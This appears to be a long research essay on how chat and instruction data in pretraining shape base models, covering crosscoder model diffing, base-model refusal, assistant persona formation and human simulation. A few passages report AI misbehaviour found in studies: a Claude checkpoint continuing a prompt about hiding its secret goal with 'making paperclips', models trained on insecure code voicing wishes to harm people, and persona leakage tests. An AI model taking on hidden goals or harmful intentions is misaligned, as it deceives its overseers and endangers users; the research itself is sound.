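Anyone who proposes a new reinforcement learning method should test it on several model families, including at least one with documented training data. Testing several families shows whether the method depends on something peculiar to Qwen, and documented data lets researchers look for the cause. In the revised abstract of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues also recommend testing on diverse models.

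A run with random rewards is a useful control, but one run is too few, as the OLMo 2 results show. Researchers should also test the starting model with its best prompt, or they may attribute gains to the training method that a better prompt could have produced. The starting model's score alone is a poor guide to what training can achieve. Mao and colleagues describe two OLMo checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems before training. After training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% and the other 55% in their best runs.

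Olmo 3 is a documented model suitable for such tests. Ettinger and colleagues released problems for reinforcement learning from its base model, covering mathematics, code, instruction-following and chat, after removing those that overlapped with its pretraining or mid-training data. This deals with leakage, but Olmo 3 Base was also trained on instruction data, so a study of what reinforcement learning adds to a base model without such training would have to start from an earlier Olmo 3 checkpoint.

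## What can comparing a base model with its chat version show if both have seen chat data?

Model diffing compares the internals of two related models, such as a base model and its chat version, to try to find what changed inside the model. Test scores can show only that post-training changed it. The comparison can reveal what a developer's post-training did, but if the base model had already learned from chats, it understates what assistant training as a whole created.

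Comparing a base model with its chat version borrows an idea from programming, where people review a new version of a program by reading only the lines that changed. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes the hope of checking a model's safety in the same way. Post-training also uses far less compute than pretraining, so there should be less to inspect. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* suggests that the method might have caught an OpenAI update that made a model excessively flattering.

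### How a crosscoder compares two models

At each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called an activation. A number in the list rarely stands for a single concept, because models seem to store many concepts in the same numbers. Researchers therefore train a separate small network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and each ideally corresponds to one concept, such as French text or a request for a summary.

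A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models. Researchers run the same text through both models and record the activations h_base and h_chat at each token. The crosscoder's encoder combines them into a single strength fⱼ for each feature j:

fⱼ = ReLU(e_base,ⱼ · h_base + e_chat,ⱼ · h_chat + bⱼ)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and training sets the encoder vectors e and the constant bⱼ. The decoder then rebuilds each model's activation from the same strengths, but with a separate direction d for each model (plus a constant, left out here):

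ĥ_base = Σⱼ fⱼ d_base,ⱼ  and  ĥ_chat = Σⱼ fⱼ d_chat,ⱼ

Training minimizes this loss:

L = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + μ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖d_base,ⱼ‖ + ‖d_chat,ⱼ‖)

The first two terms measure how badly the crosscoder reconstructs the activations. The last term, weighted by μ, is a sparsity penalty that keeps the number of active features small.

If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base direction is useless and the penalty should shrink it to zero. The relative norm compares the lengths of the two directions:

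R = ½ [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

R is 1 if the base direction has zero length, 0 if the chat direction does, and 0.5 if the two directions are equally long. Researchers commonly call a feature chat-only if R is at least 0.9 and shared if R is between 0.4 and 0.6.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Between four and five thousand features were exclusive to each model. Most of these were hard to interpret, and Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive features tend to fire often and mix several concepts. But some of the base-only features represented the kinds of human-assistant conversation that Anthropic trains Claude not to have. The base model may have learned to represent these conversations from chat transcripts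 or from other dialogue.

### Features that only look new

A relative norm near 1 does not prove that the base model lacks a concept. Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) that the sparsity penalty can make a feature that both models share look chat-only.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes an amount u to a model's activation, and the crosscoder rebuilds it with an amount v. If we ignore all other features, the loss for that model is:

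(u − v)² + μv

This is lowest at v = u − μ/2, or at v = 0 if u is less than μ/2. If μ is 0.4, a concept with u = 1 in the chat model gets v = 0.8, while the same concept with u = 0.15 in the base model gets v = 0. The relative norm is then 1, even though the base model uses the concept too, but more weakly.

The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. The penalty is f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) for one shared feature of strength f, and f‖d_base‖ + f‖d_chat‖ for two separate features of the same strength. These are equal, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature. In a comparison of Google's Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs pointing in nearly the same direction. About 60% of the pairs fired mostly in different contexts, so some of them reflect a real change in when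 the model uses a concept.

To catch both errors, Minder and colleagues test how well a supposedly chat-only feature explains the base model's activations. They take the feature's chat direction and find the multiple β that fits the base activations best:

β_base = the β that minimizes Σ ‖β f d_chat − h_base‖²

They do the same for the chat model and calculate ν = β_base / β_chat. A ν near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ν near 1 means both models have it equally. Suppose a concept is equally strong in both models, but the base model uses it in only 70% of the cases where the feature fires. Then ν is about 0.7, even if the crosscoder shrank the base direction to zero.

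They also trained crosscoders without the penalty. This version, called BatchTopK, keeps only the strongest features, an average of k per token. Nothing in it pushes the base direction towards zero, and splitting a concept uses up two of the limited places. The table compares the two versions on five pairs of models. A feature counts as false if it looks exclusive to the fine-tuned model but has a ν above 0.6.

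| Models compared | Exclusive features, with penalty | False | Exclusive features, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| A 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

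A researcher using the penalty would have reported about 24 times as many new features in Gemma's chat version as one using BatchTopK, and most of those reports would have been wrong. BatchTopK's chat-only features also made more sense, and included one for questions about the model's own experiences and one for false statements by the user.

Minder and colleagues then tested whether the features affect behavior. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms, added their chat directions to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's. Near the start of a reply, the half with the higher relative norms closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%, so relative norm helps indicate which BatchTopK features matter for behavior.

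BatchTopK can make the opposite mistake and miss new features. A shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers the total error by 1.2, so training favors it over a chat-only feature that lowers the error by 1.0 in one model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested this on ten models, each fine-tuned to have one narrow behavior. BatchTopK crosscoders found the relevant features in at most five of them, while a crosscoder that reserved part of its dictionary for non-shared features found them in all ten. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also reserves features for each model. A short list of chat-only features is therefore weak evidence that post-training changed little.

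*SAE on activation differences* trains a dictionary directly on h_chat − h_base instead of sorting features into shared and exclusive ones, so the dictionary can also include features that only became stronger. But this method, too, measures only the change since the released base model.

### When the base model already knows about chats

Some of the differences between a base model and its chat version relate to the chat format. In Gemma 2 2B, about 40% of the chat-only features fired mainly on the tokens of the chat template. Minder and colleagues gave the later layers the chat model's activations at those tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. The resulting predictions were at least as close to the chat model's as those produced by adding the most chat-specific half of the features.

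In an earlier crosscoder for the same two Gemma models, trained without the chat template, 1.6% of features were classified as chat-only, compared with 4.3% in the one that Minder and colleagues trained with the same kind of penalty. The earlier crosscoder also had fewer features in total, which may explain part of the difference. Qwen trained the control tokens of Qwen3.5-9B-Base during pretraining, so that model presumably shares many template features with its chat version. A diff of the two would then show fewer new features, even if Qwen's post-training changed the model as much as Google's changed Gemma.

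The same can happen with features for refusal or self-description. The table below uses invented numbers to show the length of each feature's direction in a clean base model, the released base model and the chat model, along with the relative norm from two comparisons.

| Feature | Clean | Released base | Chat | R, released base and chat | R, clean and chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text is in French | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
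| The assistant's turn begins | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Refusing a harmful request | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| The speaker is an AI | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| The user has said something false | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the released base as the starting point, only the feature for false statements is chat-only. The features for the assistant's turn and for refusal count as shared, and the feature for being an AI falls between the categories. With the clean model as the starting point, four of the five features are chat-only.

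Both comparisons are correct. The first suits a developer who wants to know what the latest post-training run changed. A researcher who used it to find out which parts of the assistant come from ordinary text would wrongly include turn-taking and refusal.

Pretraining can also include safety training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) trained models on pretraining text with added reflections about safety. Before any fine-tuning, a set of attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time against the ordinary base model, and 2.92% and 1.01% against two versions trained with the reflections. If someone compared one of these versions with its chat model, they would probably find that the two share much of the mechanism for resisting attacks.

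This matters for a common conclusion in interpretability, that post-training mostly reuses what the model already has. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists several studies that support it, including one in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism for tracking entities. These studies show that the starting model had the mechanism, but not that it came from ordinary web text. Ordinary text may well be the source in some cases, since *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions for character traits very early in pretraining.

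### Base models that refuse harmful requests

Refusal is the best-known test of whether post-training creates a behavior or strengthens one the base model already had. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane et al. (2024) tested many researchers' assumption that models learn to refuse only in fine-tuning. They gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and counted a response as a refusal if it began with a common refusal phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI".

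The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing indiscriminately.

Kissane and colleagues then looked for a refusal mechanism shared by base and chat models. Using 32 pairs of requests, they computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Base models refused more than 88% of harmful requests when this direction was added to their activations, whether it came from the base model or its chat version. Adding the direction also made base models refuse harmless requests. Further tests on Qwen and Gemma supported the view that their chat training had reinforced an existing mechanism.

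LLaMA 1's web data, by contrast, dates from before November 2022, so it contains no ChatGPT answers. The base model still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while those of its chat version, Vicuna, were long and moralizing. The base model's own direction often produced what the researchers call an incompetent refusal, in which the model says that it does not understand the request or is unable to help. The chat model's direction could make the base model refuse, but the further tests did not show that both models relied on the same mechanism. Triggering refusal in one model with another model's direction is therefore weak evidence that the two refuse in the same way.

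Kissane and colleagues suggest that leaked ChatGPT text might explain the contrast, but they do not claim to have shown it. LLaMA 1 is also older and less capable, and it sometimes just repeated the request. It is the only model in the comparison from before ChatGPT.

Later work suggests the answer depends on the model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared the refusal directions of a base model and its post-trained version. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 checkpoints from late in pretraining. This was about twice the level of a matched control, so the base model had a weak precursor of the refusal mechanism, but post-training built most of it. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), an OLMo base model rarely refused, while every post-trained checkpoint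 refused nearly all the harmful prompts.

### Were Qwen and Gemma "pure" base models?

A commenter on Kissane and colleagues' post doubted that these were really base models and suspected that the developers had added some safety fine-tuning before release. The commenter suggested testing Pythia, whose training data is public.

Another commenter replied with an explanation from the developers' own reports. Qwen2's pretraining included instruction data and synthetic text from earlier Qwen models, and Google had filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe text. A third participant objected that a model trained on such a mixture is still trained to predict the next word. Nobody disputed that, but the two sides disagreed over whether the text still counted as "the internet". One side defined a base model by its training objective and the other by its data.

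The commenters inferred that Qwen 1.5 had seen instruction data because Qwen2 had, but there was stronger evidence. The Qwen2 report says that earlier Qwen models had seen instruction data too. Kissane and colleagues were also surprised that the Qwen 1.5 base model had no trouble with its chat template, a strong sign that it had trained on formatted conversations. Qwen 1.5's "shared" refusal mechanism could therefore come from chat data.

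The evidence from Gemma is less clear. In its own chat template, the Gemma base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense, so the researchers had to change the template slightly. The model had apparently not learned the format, but its refusals still resembled a chat model's. They could have come from chatbot answers on the web or from the data filtering, since removing harmful answers would make refusal a more likely continuation.

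Neither explanation covers every refusal. Kissane and colleagues found that Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had plain labels for the user and the assistant. With Vicuna's introduction, which describes a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, though many of the refusals were incompetent. This result partly changed the first reader's mind. The commenter who had blamed the training data also withdrew that explanation because of LLaMA 1, but still thought that filtering and chat data explained why newer base models refuse more eloquently.

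That seems the most reasonable reading. Ordinary text can teach a model that people decline requests, and a prompt that names an assistant makes a refusal more likely. As one commenter put it, a model would probably expect fewer scruples from a "henchman". The jump from 13% to 100% also shows that the 48% is weak evidence about base models in general, and Kissane and colleagues warn against relying on the exact rates. Chat data may instead explain why Qwen's and Gemma's refusals sound like an AI assistant's and share a mechanism with those of their chat versions.

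### Comparing more than two checkpoints

To separate these sources, one needs to compare more than two models in the same dictionary. Separate crosscoders will not do, because each learns its own features, and feature 2,026 in one has no connection to feature 2,026 in another. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, therefore trained one crosscoder on three models: a base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning and a version with reinforcement learning. They calculated what share of each feature belongs to each model m:

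MASₘ = ‖dₘ‖₁ / (‖d_base‖₁ + ‖d_SFT‖₁ + ‖d_RL‖₁)

The subscript 1 means that the length is the sum of the absolute values in the vector. For the invented lengths above, the formula gives the feature for the assistant's turn 0 in the clean model, 0.47 in the released base and 0.53 in the chat model. This shows that the feature entered before post-training, which we could not tell by comparing only the two released models.

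Shi and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning created many features of its own, while reinforcement learning created few. The count for fine-tuning may be too high, because they used the kind of sparsity penalty that inflates the number of exclusive features. Their base models were also Qwen models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B-Base. When they strengthened 16 features in Qwen2.5-7B, it correctly answered 56% of the science questions it had previously missed in their test. They conclude that the base model already had the necessary knowledge, but because it is a Qwen model, it is unclear how much of that knowledge came from instruction data.

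The length of a direction also cannot show how often a model uses a feature. Minder and colleagues left this as an open problem, since the encoder mixes the activations of both models. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, found a way around it. Their crosscoder has three inputs: a student model before training, the same student after training, and the teacher it learned from. To read one version of the student, they put its activation into both student inputs and keep the teacher's fixed. If S is the sum of the two student encoders, switching from the earlier to the later version changes the features' inputs by:

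S (h_after − h_before)

The teacher's part cancels out, so any change in the features comes from the student. This also works for checkpoints that the crosscoder was not trained on.

In three experiments, the student gained no new features, and the firing rates of at least 98% of its frequently used features changed by less than 20%. But the student was a DeepSeek-R1 distillation, so the result applies to a late step in training and provides little evidence about how a model first becomes an assistant.

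Other crosscoders compare checkpoints from pretraining. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) follows features across the checkpoints of a training run, and *Learning to Read Out* (2026) gives each feature one direction per checkpoint, so the direction's length can change over time. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares three checkpoints at once and ranks features by how much they contribute to the correct answer rather than by length. Such crosscoders could show whether a feature for the assistant's turn grew during mid-training, but only if the developer has released checkpoints from before and after mid-training.

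## Can a base model trained on dialogue still speak in any voice?

A base model can have internal features for the assistant and still write convincingly as someone else. Novelists who want varied characters, social scientists who use models in place of survey respondents, and researchers who study how an assistant's character forms all rely on that range. Chat data in pretraining could narrow it in two ways. The assistant could become the model's default voice when the prompt gives few clues about who is speaking, or it could also appear in text that clearly belongs to someone else. The second would be worse, because a better prompt would not reliably fix it.

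### The simulator view

In the 2022 essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer janus argued that a base model has no voice of its own. It continues a text in the manner of whatever author or scene the text implies, so it would continue a letter from a farmer as the farmer and a physics paper as a physicist. Janus calls the model a simulator and the characters it produces "simulacra". Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* similarly describes a base model as having "no default personality".

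Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put this idea into a formula. Let c be the conversation so far, u the next utterance, and z the unstated speaker, including that person's mood, beliefs and goals:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here p(z | c) is the probability of each speaker z given the conversation c, and p(u | c, z) is the probability that this speaker says u. Suppose a short prompt leaves two possible speakers, a forum user (70%) and an AI assistant (30%). If the forum user would open with "Certainly!" 1% of the time and the assistant 40%, the model opens that way about 13% of the time. If a longer prompt cuts the assistant's probability to 0.1%, the model opens with "Certainly!" about 1% of the time, nearly the same as the forum user's own rate.

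On this view, chats in pretraining make the assistant's voice more likely by default, when the prompt is short, but don't change how the other speakers talk. The model can still write in their voices, as in the earlier calculation with bare questions and forum headers.

Developers also wouldn't need to prompt a base model to simulate a chatbot if chat data already made it answer as an assistant. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators* describes this prompting as the first step in building a chatbot. Developers then use rewards and punishments until that persona becomes the default. In a 2023 passage that the RLHF Book quotes, Scott Alexander described the result: "Now it only ever simulates one character, the HHH Assistant" (helpful, honest and harmless).

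### How the assistant's character got filled in

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist's essay *the void* (2025) identifies a gap in this account. When Anthropic's researchers wrote their early prompt with fourteen helpful conversations, the AI it portrayed did not exist, so the training data contained no examples of it. The description "helpful, honest and harmless" leaves mostly open what such a character wants or how it responds to an insult. The model had to fill in the rest from other text, such as science fiction. After companies released chatbots, people wrote about how they behaved. That writing entered the next models' pretraining data, and the character became more definite with each generation.

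Some observations fit this explanation. Anthropic reports in its Claude 4 model card that an early checkpoint sometimes wrote text resembling the public transcripts of an earlier Anthropic experiment on deceptive behavior. Marks and colleagues report that when they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, it continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about AI takeover. They think it very unlikely that post-training rewarded that goal.

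Training a model on descriptions of an assistant can also change the model's behavior, even without example conversations. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model had seen no German replies by Pangolin, but it answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin.

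A clean base model, trained without any instruction data, still learns from essays, news stories and complaints about chatbots if its developer keeps recent web pages. If the account in *the void* is right, such a model would learn the assistant as a character, even if it seldom answered a bare question. It could also pick up traits its developer never chose, including those of other companies' assistants.

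The character may not be getting more coherent as this text accumulates. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)* (2026), nostalgebraist writes that assistants seem to be getting less coherent even as models become more capable, though this is an impression rather than a measurement. Such a decline would make sense if the newer text described many different assistants, because a model trained on it would have more differences to reconcile.

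A critic of *the void* replied that post-training exerts far more pressure than a few extra documents in pretraining. Suppose there are only two possible characters, a good one and a bad one:

odds after post-training = odds before × strength of the post-training evidence

If pretraining text about dangerous AI makes the bad character four times more likely before post-training, but the post-training examples then shift the odds toward the good one by a factor of a million, the initial factor of four hardly matters. But many characters could behave identically in every post-training example. The examples can't distinguish between two such characters, so their relative odds still depend on pretraining. Post-training may therefore settle how the assistant behaves in familiar situations and leave more of its behavior elsewhere to pretraining.

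### Choosing among characters the model already has

In their persona selection model, Marks and colleagues also treat post-training as evidence about a character. They predict that training on a reply makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that prompt. They use this to explain why models trained to slip security flaws into code sometimes also generate statements about wanting to harm people. This effect disappears when the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, since writing it is then only following instructions.

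If assistants are already common in the pretraining data, this theory implies that post-training needs to do less selection. It could start from a ready-made AI assistant instead of assembling one from helpful humans and fictional robots. As with model diffing, comparing the two released models would miss the selection that happened during pretraining.

The theory also implies that the way pretraining text describes AI affects how the assistant behaves. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues, who increased the share of pretraining text about either harmful or well-behaved AI. After post-training, the assistants behaved worse or better accordingly. Marks and colleagues therefore favor adding stories about admirable AIs to pretraining or mid-training. That may make assistants safer, but it also makes the base model less useful for finding out what character would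 have emerged without them.

None of the three accounts includes the claim that chat data must crowd out other voices. But Marks and colleagues discuss what they call persona leakage, in which the assistant's traits become more likely in everything the model writes, including other characters' words. Their evidence comes from post-trained models. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message that assigned one task to heads and another to tails and stopped just before the result of the coin flip. In one case, heads meant a probability exercise and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, even though it was writing the user's words.

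The effect held across 50 combinations that varied the preferred task, the unwanted task, and which of the two went with heads. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. So leakage is possible, but Marks and colleagues observed it in a fully post-trained model, not in a base checkpoint.

A model can keep other voices even after assistant training. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat formatting, it treated the request as a line in a programming notebook and continued with the notebook's metadata instead of writing a poem. If a finished assistant can still do this, a modest share of chats in pretraining seems unlikely to erase a base model's other voices.

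### Was there ever a neutral simulator?

Calling a base model "neutral" can mean that it has no aims of its own or that it favors no voice over another. Marks and colleagues use the first sense when they describe a view of the model as a "neutral simulation engine" that doesn't push its characters towards any goal. Pretraining on chats need not affect this kind of neutrality. A model could predict an assistant on every short prompt simply because its data makes that the best prediction.

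No base model has been neutral in the second sense. The mixture formula weights speakers by how much they appear in the training text, not by how many such people exist. Kang and colleagues note that the result reflects the web's demographics and discussion habits, and that nobody knows well which groups it over- or under-represents.

Some voices are hard for a base model whatever its data mixture. Kang and colleagues point out that a model struggles to write as someone who knows less than it does. It reproduces many typical human misconceptions and faulty solution methods, but usually less often than people do. Web text also contains little dialogue that follows one person over months or years, and it records what people say they did more often than what they actually did.

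An older base model is therefore a poor sample of humanity, but its advantage as a baseline is that it was trained before modern chatbots had written any text. For research on where the assistant comes from, this matters more than neutrality.

### Sampling AI characters from DeepSeek

An informal experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1-Base gives some idea of what AI characters a recent base model produces. The prompt was one sentence introducing a conversation between a human and an AI named "Grok-5", "Claude-5" or "GPT-5". The experimenter collected 50 completions of up to 2,000 tokens for each name. One Claude model summarized them, and another flagged some for closer reading.

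The model usually added details first, such as changing "Claude-5" to "Claude-5.1-Sonnet", and then introduced the conversation in the style of a press release or a casual post. Some of the chats were ordinary questions and answers. In one, GPT-5 gave the familiar reply that it was an AI language model without feelings. In another, supposedly recorded in Boston in 2017, GPT-5 said it was conscious. Others included a Grok that served as a comic-book villain's minion and a Claude that lavishly praised a vague plan for making AI safe.

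The prompt asked for an AI, so these samples don't show the assistant appearing where it doesn't belong. They suggest that this base model had learned many AI characters rather than one fixed assistant, which is what *the void* would lead us to expect. The most relevant samples are those in which the "human" turned out to be another chatbot, because there an AI voice took over a part that the prompt gave to a person. In one, the human's turns came from a character called Prometheus, which described itself as a large language model.

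The experiment cannot show how common this is or what caused it. Many completions were incoherent, and the experimenter picked the examples by hand and ignored the Claude model's judgments of whether the characters were well-behaved because they were so unreliable. The experiment also had no older base model for comparison.

### Steering base models towards the assistant

The steering experiment in *The Assistant Axis*, mentioned earlier, tests more systematically what a base model associates with the assistant. Its method begins with a chat model playing 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. For each role, the chat model answers 240 questions under five different role descriptions, which gives 1,200 responses. Averaging the internal activations over the responses that fit a role produces one vector for that role. The axis is the difference between the model's default behavior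 and the roles:

v = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average of the role vectors)

The experiment added multiples of v to the activations of the Gemma and Llama base models while they completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". It collected 400 completions for each opening and steering strength, and a judge model sorted them into eight to ten categories.

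With more steering, the speakers more often had supportive jobs, such as therapist and consultant, and more often described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful. In both models, the speakers mentioned religious or spiritual purposes much less often. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, and Llama's became less creative and less curious.

The helpful humans in these results suggest that neither base model already had an AI assistant at that end of the axis. This is weak evidence, though, because "My job is to" is a much more likely opening for a person than for an AI. Both models also date from well after ChatGPT's release, so we cannot learn from them what a model trained without any chatbot text would do. The same test on Qwen3.5-9B-Base would be more informative. If its completions began to read like an AI describing its service to users, that would mean the model already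 linked being helpful with being an AI before post-training.

*The Assistant Axis* also reports that the main dimensions along which characters vary are nearly identical in Gemma's base and chat versions. But the base model was reading responses that the chat version had written, so the result doesn't show that it would write these characters as well as it can tell them apart.

### Predicting what people choose

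Psychology experiments test more strictly whether a model can write as a person, because they record what real people did. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. In one experiment, participants pressed one key if a compound word existed and another if it did not. One participant rejected "seaplane", a real word. A good model of people must assign some probability to such mistakes.

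Binz and colleagues scored each model by its loss on the participants' responses, given the transcript so far. They compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with their post-trained versions, and expressed the difference in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

The base model did better in almost every pair. The average disadvantage was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models adapted to images. These effects are small by the usual convention, which counts even 0.2 as small, but they were consistent across model families, sizes and prompt formats. They were largest in experiments on language and reasoning.

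Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models' top choice matched the human response less often than the base model's did. If post-training had only made the models' answers less varied than people's, their top choice should still have matched at least as often. Post-training must therefore also have changed which answers the models favor.

The results for successive Qwen generations bear more directly on instruction data. The gap between base and instruction-tuned models was 0.02 for Qwen2, 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5, while the base models got better at predicting people. The best model in the comparison was Qwen2.5-72B. Smaller base models from the same family answered every bare mathematics question in Liu and colleagues' test.

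Qwen's base models did not get worse at representing people across generations, though their scores should have fallen if chats in pretraining had been steadily harming this ability. The gap between the base and post-trained models did not narrow either, as would probably be expected if pretraining had taken over more and more of the assistant training. But Qwen's other data and methods also changed between generations, so its base models might have improved even more without instruction data, and heavier post-training could have widened the gap.

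Psych-201 also gives the models a great deal of context. A transcript includes the experiment's instructions and the participant's earlier responses, which make it obvious that the speaker is a human participant. The simulator view predicts good results there even for a model that sounds like an assistant whenever it has little context.

This may also explain why short personal descriptions didn't help. Binz and colleagues put interview questions about age, nationality, education and similar facts before the transcripts, and the effect ranged only from −0.02 to 0.02. A person's age may add little when the transcript already contains dozens of their choices. Kang and colleagues argue that a few demographic facts fit too many people to identify one, and that samples of someone's own dialogue or a long life story work better.

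*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tunes fourteen base models, deliberately chosen over their post-trained versions, on 10.7 million human choices. One of them, Olmo 3 7B, had assistant conversations in its mid-training data, so choosing the checkpoint labeled "base" did not avoid assistant training altogether.

### Writing the next turn for a human speaker

Kang and colleagues tested free text instead of choices. Seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families wrote a human speaker's next turn in five collections of dialogue, including Reddit threads, conversations with chatbots, and conversations about arranging travel. Each model wrote eight versions of every turn. The base models received only the dialogue to continue, while the tuned models also received an instruction to simulate the user.

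They compared the results with real turns using MAUVE, a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when two collections of text are more similar. The base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on Reddit and on two sets of chatbot conversations, and the tuned models scored substantially lower.

One of the travel dialogues shows what went wrong. A user with a private list of preferences, including outdoor seating, was greeted and asked how they were. The real person and the base model only said they were fine, but the tuned model immediately went on to ask for recommendations and list its preferences. Across model families, the tuned models' turns received three to seven times as many preference labels as those of people or base models. Part of this difference comes from the labeling software, which recognized a preference more easily when the model repeated the preference's wording.

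Base models were not better on every measure. Kang and colleagues also labeled what each turn did, such as giving information or making a request, and measured how far the mix of labels differed from that of real users. Qwen2.5-14B's tuned version was closer to real users than its base version on single turns (0.119 against 0.175, where 0 means identical), but the two were almost equal over sequences of three turns. On those sequences, Qwen3-14B's base version was clearly closer than its reasoning version (0.331 against 0.389).

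Chats in pretraining might even help a base model imitate chatbot users, since they also train it to predict the user's turns. This could work if real people wrote those turns, but if another model wrote them, the base model would learn to imitate a chatbot's version of a user, perhaps one like Prometheus.

A model can have a MAUVE score near 1 and still occasionally write in the assistant's voice. If 2% of its Reddit comments were in that voice, a novelist or a social scientist would notice them, but the score might barely change because the collection as a whole would still look much like real comments.

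Kang and colleagues propose a "tandem" method that would catch some of these intrusions. The base model writes several candidate turns, and an instruction-tuned model chooses one without rewriting it. This method scored almost the same as the base models on MAUVE and came closer to people on three-turn sequences, at 0.280. It can remove an intrusion only if at least one candidate is free of it.

### The missing experiment

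Almost all of this evidence compares base models with chat models. It shows that full post-training narrows the range of a model's voices or makes them less human, but not whether instruction data in pretraining does the same. Testing that requires two base checkpoints that differ only in their instruction data.

Bilibili's pair of models, one trained with instruction data and one without, comes close to testing this. A better design would start from one pre-anneal checkpoint and train four copies on equal amounts of text. The first would get ordinary documents, the second conversations between people, the third questions and answers with no AI speaker, and the fourth assistant transcripts. The second copy matters because dialogue might change a model's voice even without an assistant.

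Each copy would then continue some prompts that only hint at who is speaking and others that make it clear. The score would be the intrusion rate, the share of continuations that show signs of the assistant the prompt doesn't justify. These include calling oneself an AI, offering further help, adding a disclaimer, or breaking a letter into bullet points. The rates below are invented to show how the results could distinguish a changed default from leakage.

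| Prompt | No assistant transcripts | With transcripts, only the default changes | With transcripts, the voice leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question alone | 5% | 80% | 80% |
| The question under a username and date | 2% | 6% | 20% |
| The question at the end of several pages of a farmer's letters | 1% | 1% | 3% |

The first row is the easiest to test, but it cannot separate the two possibilities. The last row can separate them, but detecting a rise from 1% to 3% with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level would require roughly 770 continuations from each checkpoint. These should come from many different prompts, because repeated continuations of one prompt are not independent.

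The judge should score each text without seeing which checkpoint wrote it. It should also score real human continuations for comparison, since farmers sometimes offer help too. If the judge is itself a chat model, people should check a sample of its labels, because it may label an assistant's style as ordinary good writing.

Besides the intrusion rate, the test should measure the probability each checkpoint assigns to the farmer's real next letter, because a small model could avoid sounding like an assistant and still fail to sound like the farmer. If that probability falls only in the copy trained on assistant transcripts, the transcripts have narrowed the range of voices the model can write in, even if it never calls itself an AI.

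## Do base checkpoints trained on dialogue lose variety and calibration?

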